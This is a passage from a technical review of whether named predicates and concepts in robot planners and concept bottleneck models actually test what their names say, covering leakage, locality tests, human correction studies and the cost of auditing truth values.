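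No experiment has tested all three approaches on the same tasks, and none of these papers measured whether people could find faults by reading the states. The nearest comparison with an unreadable policy is Wang and colleagues' test of ACT, a network that learns to turn images into motions. ACT scored zero on both physical tasks, but it was trained on 20 demonstrations, which is few for such a network, and it was not a large VLA. Researchers who isolated the contribution of symbols found that preconditions and effects improved planning, while meaningful names mainly reduced learning time.

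Readable symbols can also be added to a VLA as a check that can stop it. Jin and colleagues had a VLM fill in a short form before each motion, with entries such as the target, whether it exists and which actions the instruction forbids. The software withheld the motion if the form showed that the robot shouldn't act. When instructions were blank or impossible, or prohibited the task, OpenVLA alone produced almost the same motion as before in 92.7 per cent of cases. The check reduced this to 2.8 per cent but also blocked 6 per cent of ordinary instructions.

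The readable form performed worse on 300 invalid instructions with freer wording. It let 22 per cent through, while asking the VLM directly whether to act let 13 per cent through and blocked only 2 per cent of ordinary instructions.

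## Concept bottleneck models: whether a name describes what its classifier tests

Unlike a probe, which reads named facts out of a network that may not use them, a concept bottleneck model makes its final decision from named concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described this design in 2020 for classifying images, but it has the same structure as a planner that receives only predicates. Since 2021, researchers have tested in several ways whether the concepts' names are accurate.

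### From a photograph to a species

Much of this research uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A concept bottleneck model for CUB first gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of 112 concepts, such as "cone beak" or "blue crown" (the crown is the top of the head). A simple second stage, usually a weighted sum, then picks the species:

scores = g(image), species = f(scores).

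Suppose the model answers "Blue Jay". A person can look up which concepts contributed most and may find a score of 0.97 for "blue crown". If the crown in the photograph is black, they can set that score to 0 and see whether the predicted species changes. In a robot, the predicate classifiers take the place of g and the planner that of f.

This explanation is only useful if the "blue crown" score depends on the colour of the crown. The standard approach is to train g on expert labels for every concept, but high accuracy on those labels does not guarantee this dependence.

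### Scores that carry more than their names

Leakage means that a concept's score contains information about the final answer beyond what the concept's true value would give. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and *GlanceNets* (2022) both demonstrate it with handwritten digits:

1. Researchers train a network to output two scores, one for "this is a 4" and one for "this is a 5".
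2. They run the network on all the other digits, for which both statements are false.
3. They train a second classifier to decide from the two scores alone whether each digit is odd or even.

Four of the remaining digits are even and four are odd, so guessing is right about half the time. The true values of the concepts don't help, because they are the same for every image. Yet the second classifier does better with the raw scores than with scores rounded to true or false. Suppose a typical 9 scores 0.20 for "4", because the shapes are similar, and a typical 0 scores 0.01. Both scores round to false, but the second classifier can use the difference to tell the digits apart.

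A common measure of leakage, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), compares a concept's score with its true value:

leakage = max(0, (I(score; answer) − I(true value; answer)) / H(answer)).

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces it. If the true value removes 10 per cent of the uncertainty and the score removes 15 per cent, the leakage is 0.05.

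Leakage can account for most of a model's accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, each for a part of an object. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| What the final stage receives | Concepts correct | Classes correct |
|---|---|---|
| The true concept values | 100 | about 12 |
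| Predicted true-or-false values (three models) | 98 | 9–10 |
| Predicted scores (standard model) | 99 | 71 |

The concepts' true values are enough to identify the class only about 12 per cent of the time. The standard model's class accuracy is 71 per cent, so most of that accuracy must come from information that the concept names don't describe, even though 99 per cent of the model's concept predictions are correct. A person who read its list of concepts would learn little about why it chose one class over another.

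A low leakage score can also mean that a model's decision bypasses the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the standard model scored 0.052 and a variant called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer directly from the image. This can't happen with a symbolic planner, because the atoms are its only input.

### What true-or-false values prevent

Most of the robots in earlier sections round every answer to true or false before planning, so 0.20 and 0.01 both become false. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that do the same. However, these models fail when they have too few concepts, as on PartImageNet. This is arguably an advantage for an auditor, because a robot that lacks a necessary predicate fails visibly instead of succeeding for reasons that nobody can inspect.

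Rounding reduces the information that can pass through the atoms but doesn't eliminate it. Each atom carries at most one bit, but the 65 atoms of the larger kitchen have 2⁶⁵, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, possible combinations. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports that even a modest number of random, meaningless true-or-false concepts can capture more about a set of digits than one might expect.

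But hidden information can affect a decision only if a later stage learns to use it. In ViPlan, people wrote the operators, so no later stage could learn to use such information. RoVLaP passes probabilities to its planner, but its operators are hand-written too. The risk is greater in pix2pred and VisualPredicator, which learn their operators from data and select predicates for their usefulness.

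Suppose a robot has seen 20 demonstrations of pouring from a jug, and the VLM has proposed both Full(jug) and Filled(jug). For Full, the VLM judges the water level, but glare on the glass makes it wrong 10 per cent of the time. For Filled, its answer depends on whether the jug is next to the sink, where the demonstrator always left it after filling it. If the errors are independent, Full has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of being right in all 20 cases, while Filled is right in all of them. A search that selects predicates for useful labels will keep Filled and discard Full, even though Full is the one whose name describes what the VLM checks. The robot may then try to pour from an empty jug that somebody left by the sink. Rounding doesn't help, because both predicates already produce true-or-false values, and people can't detect the problem from the names.

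### Does the answer depend on the right part of the image?

One way to find such a classifier is to cover the part of the image that the name refers to. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, did this with photographs of birds. If a "tail colour" score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change it much more than covering another part of the bird. These are the average changes in the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

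| Images and model | Relevant part covered | Another part covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated shapes, standard model | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, standard model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, standard model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concepts labelled by CLIP | 0.053 | 0.052 |

In one photograph, the model predicted the tail's colour correctly even when the tail was covered. Raman and colleagues conclude that it inferred the colour from the head or body. Such inference works because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated in the training photographs. In the images with two shapes, where the shape on one side gave no information about the shape on the other, the model relied on the relevant part of the image.

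A stricter test on the artificial images searched for the most damaging change anywhere outside the relevant part. In seven-layer networks, such changes moved the average score by at least 0.9, even though the networks labelled every concept correctly on ordinary images. A camera would be very unlikely to produce these changes by chance, so the result matters more for deliberate attacks than for ordinary use in a kitchen.

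Alshami and colleagues used heat maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. With one common method, about 40 per cent of the heat for a typical bird concept fell on the correct part of the bird, compared with about 5 per cent for the small object parts in another dataset, Pascal-Part. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the method, another of which gave up to 68 per cent for birds, and on the size of the part, since a map spread evenly over the image would put little of its heat on a small part.

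The most direct evidence comes from changing one feature of a bird and keeping the rest the same. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of familiar species with one unfamiliar feature, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. They tested whether models trained on CUB would report the new feature and stop reporting the old one.

| Who judged the images | New feature reported | Old feature dropped |
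|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 97% |
| Standard model | 41% | 52% |
| Best model at reporting the new feature | 46% | 87% |

The standard model had been right about the same kinds of feature 96 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs. For the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, it produced exactly the concepts listed for a normal Blue Jay. It had apparently recognised the species first and then filled in the features, although the design is supposed to guarantee the opposite order.

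Some of this is due to the labels. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, so a model can match them well by memorising the species. But models trained on separate labels for each photograph did no better, reporting the new feature at most 33 per cent of the time.

### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Expert labels are expensive, so newer concept bottleneck models get theirs from VLMs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares these labels with human annotations on three image collections: CUB (birds), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and Shapes3d (computer-generated coloured shapes). The table gives precision and then recall, the share of true labels that the VLM found, as percentages averaged over all concepts.

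| Model | Birds | Faces | Rendered shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
| LLaVA-Phi3, which answers questions | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |

Shapes and colours ought to be the easiest concepts here. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered pictures differed too much from the models' training images. That explanation fits VisualPredicator's trouble with wood and metal in a simulator, and it means that good labels for one kind of image don't guarantee good labels for another.

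The follow-up *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can give good answers even when its concepts are poor. One of the models tested, the Label-free CBM, trains a network to match CLIP's scores for how well each concept's description fits an image. The table compares it with a model trained on expert labels. The task columns give F1 scores, and the concept columns give the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.50 for guessing.

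| Task | Task score, expert labels | Task score, CLIP labels | Concept score, expert labels | Concept score, CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill-shaped object | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Tell a celebrity's gender | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Name a bird's species | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Tell whether a skin lesion is benign | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

On birds, the model with CLIP's labels named the species almost as well as the model with expert labels, but its concept scores were slightly worse than guessing. Testing only the species names would not have revealed this problem.

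However, expert labels don't prevent leakage. The earlier study used a different measure, which runs from 0 to 1, and found leakage of 0.41 on faces for the model with expert labels and 0.99 for a model trained on LLaVA's answers.

A small number of expert labels can greatly improve the concepts. With 340 labelled training images per collection, the method from *Concepts Worth Having* raised the four concept scores in the last column to between 0.82 and 0.95. A robotics team could probably label that many photographs of its own kitchen in a few days.

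These results are a poor guide to a robot that queries a strong model in late 2026, because CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA-Phi3 is small and old. Many of these systems also use the VLM only to label training images, then train another network on those labels, so the name has less influence on what the final classifier tests.

### UNDERSTAND and G0034

Long before these models, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about misleading names in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), an essay about bad habits in the field. He called one such habit the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do. In a passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), his example is a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The researcher is assuming what they need to show, and may be the person most misled by the name. McDermott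 suggests calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone can still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

Several predicates in earlier sections would fail this test. Calling the height rule G0034 instead of Holding would make the mismatch easier to notice. UniPred's HandEmpty classifier would work equally well under any other label.

The best reply to McDermott is that the name of a predicate can affect its truth value when a VLM judges it. Renaming cooked(patty1) changes the prompt and may change the VLM's answer, whereas renaming a function in an ordinary program doesn't change what the function does.

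*SUB* contains some evidence for this reply. To filter the generated pictures, Bader and colleagues asked InternVL-2.5-8B, a small question-answering VLM, which feature each bird had. They kept a picture only if the model chose the new feature, and people then confirmed nearly all of the labels. So for thousands of strange birds, the VLM's answer followed the named property rather than the species. The test doesn't measure how often the VLM does this, because the filter removed every picture the model got wrong, along with many it got right with less confidence.

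VLMs that only match images to text did worse. The best of them, EVA-CLIP, chose the new feature 47 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance and 92 per cent for people. All six of these models still chose the old feature two to three times as often as chance. The name influenced their answers, but so did their associations with the species.

The reply therefore shows only that the answer depends on the name, while an auditor needs to know whether it depends on the property. Given the word "cooked", a VLM may check whether the patty is on a bun, and its answer would still depend on the word. The rest of the prompt also affects the answer. In pix2pred, for example, the prompt included earlier labels, which the VLM sometimes simply carried over. A VLM's predicate name is better evidence of what the VLM tests than a name somebody added afterwards, but it still needs checking.

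### Checks an auditor could run

Because the name is part of the prompt, an auditor can apply McDermott's advice in a few minutes. The auditor replaces cooked(patty1) with G0034(patty1), leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asks for the truth values again. An accurate classifier should answer Unknown. If it still gives the right values, they must come from the skill names, the earlier labels or some other part of the prompt.

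*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes running a similar test on concept bottleneck models by retraining each one after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that the names no longer match what the images show. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent with ten classes, and any accuracy above that is leakage. The equivalent test for a robot that learns its operators would be to shuffle the truth values between demonstrations and see whether it still solves any tasks.

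The other checks change the scene but keep the name the same. This is easier with a robot than it was with birds, because the robot can change the scene itself, without an image generator. It can open a cabinet between two photographs taken from the same position, or close its fingers on nothing to show a hand that is empty but not open.

Some experiments with robot predicates come close to these checks, although most of them had another purpose:

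| Check | Result if the name is accurate | Related experiment with robot predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples, such as closed fingers with nothing between them | The answer follows the named property | UniPred's HandEmpty on new objects and backgrounds, but without scenes designed to separate the two explanations |
| Change only the named property | That atom changes, and unrelated atoms don't | The wood and metal blocks in VisualPredicator, which the researchers recoloured to get a working model |
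| Cover the relevant object | The answer becomes Unknown | ViPlan's blank images, which removed the whole scene at once |
| Use a synonym | The answer stays the same | VAP-TAMP's five wordings, which it used for voting |
| Use a meaningless name | The answer becomes Unknown | UniPred without names in its prompt, which tested how it proposes predicates and not how a VLM judges them |

ViPlan's test with blank images shows that the VLM needed the picture to give useful answers, but not which part of the picture it needed. The synonym check works only if the wordings mean the same thing, and VAP-TAMP's sometimes don't.

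The test also needs enough pairs. A classifier that passes 30 independent before-and-after pairs without a mistake could still have a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent, because a classifier that fails on one pair in ten would pass all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with the usual 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 pairs without a mistake. The pairs should cover different objects, lighting and camera positions, because 300 pairs showing the same cabinet would mostly repeat one test.

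## InterPreT and SCoBots: people reading and correcting a model

Named concepts help an auditor only if people can use them to find or repair faults. A few projects have recorded people doing this, usually the researchers themselves.

### From a remark to a different plan

*InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns predicates from a person's remarks. Before each action, the person confirms that the action is possible or explains why it isn't. The person also corrects the robot if it wrongly reports reaching the goal. GPT-4 turns the remarks into short Python functions like those in VisualPredicator, except that they use measurements from an object detector and a depth camera instead of VLM answers.

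Suppose the robot has to put a plate on a table mat and proposes to pick up the plate. The person types that it can't, because the plate is too large for the gripper. The correction then goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes a predicate for "too large to grasp". It adds a precondition that the robot can pick up only objects that are not too large, and records that the plate is.
2. GPT-4 writes the function. Slightly simplified, the version from the real robot returns true if the object's width is greater than the gripper's widest opening.
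3. The software runs the function on the current scene. If the result contradicts the remark, GPT-4 revises the function.
4. The software learns the operators again, with the new precondition included.

Before the remark, the planner could have the robot pick up the plate and place it on the mat. The new precondition rules this out, so the robot has to push the plate onto the mat instead.

Remarks can also repair an existing predicate. In one example, the function for "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the lower one along one axis. It returned false for a red block that was on a blue one, so GPT-4 changed it to require only that the blocks overlap.

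The person responds only to what the robot does or proposes and never has to read the functions. InterPreT therefore shows that remarks in plain language can repair a predicate, but not that people can find faults by reading one. Reading the published functions does reveal some limits. The test for "too large" measures width in only one direction, so it would classify a spoon lying lengthwise in that direction as too large, even if the robot could turn its gripper to pick it up. The operator for picking something up deletes gripper_empty but doesn't add the opposite atom, not_gripper_empty, which would matter if another operator required that atom.

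### How much feedback, and from whom

Han and colleagues trained the system on ten simple tasks per domain. The hardest test tasks combined new objects with new goals.

| Domain | Items of feedback in each training run | Hardest tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Storing objects, simulated | 17, 26 and 18 | 100% |
| Setting a table, simulated | 31, 30 and 55 | 37% |
| Cooking, simulated | 23, 22 and 38 | 83% |

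The average in simulation was 73 per cent. Table setting improved to 100 per cent when the robot started with the predicates it had learned from storing objects. On the real robot, the system solved 40 per cent (4 out of 10) of the hardest tasks. Han and colleagues attribute the weak results in one of the two real-robot domains to skills such as picking and placing, which failed more often in longer plans, and not to the predicates.

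InterPreT is presented as a method for non-experts, but no participants were recruited to test it. On the real robot, a user typed the feedback. In simulation, the feedback followed templates, some of which supplied the definition the robot needed, such as that only cups, pots and baskets are containers. When ChatGPT reworded the templates, the system still solved every test task in the storage domain, although the predicates' names changed from run to run. All the templates gave correct reasons, however, so the experiments don't show how a mistaken remark would affect the model.

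*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that 12 people typed corrections to a simulated robot arm, which had learned the intended preference by the end of the sequence. But the screen showed them the correct path next to the robot's path, so they didn't have to discover the fault themselves.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

The clearest case of someone finding a fault by reading a model comes from a video game. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents called SCoBots on nine Atari games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results. Each agent receives a list of objects, and the software computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions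 based on these relations. The software then converts the network into a decision tree, a series of comparisons that a person can follow.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read the comparisons behind one move, they found that the agent was comparing its own paddle's height with its opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. They then looked at how the opponent moved. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

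To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks failed in the same way, although heat maps of what influenced them had looked reasonable because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the fault. The new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the faulty agents, so the normal score would not have revealed the fault or the repair.

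This was a much easier case than a robot in a kitchen. The object positions came from the game's memory almost without error, and no VLM was involved, so the researchers could trust that "opponent's paddle" referred to the right object. They also acted as the experts themselves. A decision tree is readable only if it is small, and Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that trees extracted from neural networks are often too large for people to understand reliably.

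Corrections can cause new problems. In Boxing, the agents scored 69 with the researchers' guidance, which included removing concepts they considered unimportant, and 97 without it. In Skiing, the researchers added a reward for being near the two flags that the skier should pass between. The agent learned to stop there, so they had to add another reward for speed.

### A wrong value for the bread

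*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much closer to VLM predicates. A VLM such as GPT-5.1 labels training images with true-or-false concepts, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. A smaller network learns to predict these labels, and a decision tree uses the network's scores to choose a real robot's next skill.

In one example, the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree's output was to open the door instead of closing it. The researchers followed the tree's comparisons and found that "bread inside microwave" had a score of 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When they changed the score to 1, the output changed to closing the door.

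Someone who saw only the score could easily have missed this, because 0.555 looks like "probably true". The tree had learned its own threshold, so the log has to include the threshold too. The correction applied to only one decision and didn't change the network, which would probably make the same mistake with a similar image.

*Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* describes a similar correction, made by talking to the robot. In this 2025 demonstration, a user asked a Spot robot about the objects in its map and noticed that it had labelled a bag as a bicycle. The user told the robot what the object was, and the robot planned a route to the bag and fetched it. Both cases show that someone who knows the scene can correct a wrong entry, but neither measures how often people notice wrong entries.

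### Correcting operators at a desk

Better error counts exist for operators. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL operators from short descriptions of 41 actions. Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked the errors.

| Planning model | Actions | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 53 |
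| Logistics | 6 | 2 |
| Changing a tyre | 13 | 4 |

Three of the 59 errors were syntax errors, which software can detect. The other 56 were factual. For example, GPT-4's operator for picking up an object left out the condition that nothing else is on top of it. The students described the factual errors in plain English, and GPT-4 had corrected them all after 59 messages. That was three more than the number of factual errors, because GPT-4 missed one correction the first time and introduced two new errors.

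With the corrected operators, a planner solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks. All the failures came from mistranslated goals, so the students had probably found most of the serious errors. But Guan and colleagues assumed that the truth values in the starting state, which a VLM would have to supply, were all correct.

The method can also translate operators into plain English for people who don't know PDDL, but the students who found these errors knew PDDL. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, a 2026 paper on a related method, still lists studies with non-experts as future work.

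Software can't yet replace a person who reads and corrects the model. In an experiment from *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025), planning code written by an AI passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to repair faulty operators, using examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail. The best model's repairs had an F1 score of 0.87, against 0.49 for an older symbolic method. But that model's repaired operators passed only 82 per cent of the tests on average, and 6 per cent in one domain.

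### What user studies have measured

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well people predict, debug or correct a robot with and without a readable symbolic state, and none appears to have used predicates judged by a VLM. The closest studies tested other ways of showing people what a robot perceives or plans.

In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plans would succeed. The participants saw a picture of each scene with either a video of the robot's 3D map or a simulation of the plan. When a plan violated a precondition, the simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18 per cent. This is not very surprising, since the simulation could display an error message. The simulation did not significantly improve accuracy when every step ran but the final result might be wrong, though only two of the five questions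 were of this kind.

One of the faulty plans was for putting a mug in a fridge. A person can pick up the mug and then open the door with the other hand, but a one-armed robot has to open the door first. The participants knew the robot had one arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suspect they still understood "PickUp" as a human action. If so, the readable name made the plan look better than it was.

Showing people more of a robot's state doesn't necessarily help them predict its behaviour. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), people worked with a robot using either an augmented-reality display or a mobile device. Of the 15 people using the display, 13 correctly said where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 using the mobile device, but the display did not reliably help people understand the robot's state or predict what would happen next.

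People may also believe a robot when they shouldn't. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a care robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction. This happened whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. An auditor might likewise accept a neat list of atoms without checking it against the image.

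*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports a more positive view from practitioners, who said that behaviour trees, which are diagrams of a robot's decision logic, made the robot's decisions easier to understand. This was their impression, and it doesn't measure how many faults they found.

### The labour of checking 120 answers

Operators stay the same across tasks, so a person can check them once, at a desk. Guan and colleagues' household model has 271 parameters and atoms in total. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 45 minutes, plus time to think about how the actions affect each other.

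Truth values differ in every episode, and a person can check them only against the images. A ViPlan episode can involve up to 120 answers. The best available guide to the time needed is *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), in which 41 people judged whether a robot could see particular objects. They took about 7 to 11 seconds per judgement on average, depending on the display. At that pace, checking 120 answers would take 14 to 22 minutes, and a robot that attempted 50 such tasks a day would require 12 to 18 hours of checking. These are rough estimates, because judging what a robot can see is not the same task as checking truth values.

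In the same study, people were right 66 per cent of the time without a display and 95 per cent with the best one. If an auditor is right 95 per cent of the time and the VLM is wrong about 1 time in 100, the auditor would flag about seven of 120 answers, and only one of those would be a real error. Rechecking the seven would take about another minute.

An auditor who read the VLM's explanations instead of the images would save time but miss errors, because some explanations in pix2pred only repeated earlier labels. The auditor would also have to check the same fact twice, because the log that Athalye and colleagues print contains both empty(grill) and empty_grill(grill).

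A better way to save time is to check only the answers the plan relied on. The three-step plan for the cup and the cabinet has six preconditions and eight effects, which an auditor could check in about two minutes. ConceptTree's decisions are shorter, averaging fewer than four comparisons when the tree has at most four levels. But checking only those answers doesn't work when the planner finds no plan, as with the orange block in ViPlan, because the wrong answer could be anywhere in the list. And if the cup may be behind a closed door, the auditor can't tell from the image whether the answer is right.

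Random checks are a poor way to find a particular error. If one of 120 answers is wrong, a random sample of ten has only an 8 per cent chance of including it. Random checks are more useful for measuring how reliable the classifier is. Checking ten answers from each of 100 episodes would take two to three hours and, if the errors were independent, would estimate an error rate of 1 per cent to within about 0.6 percentage points.
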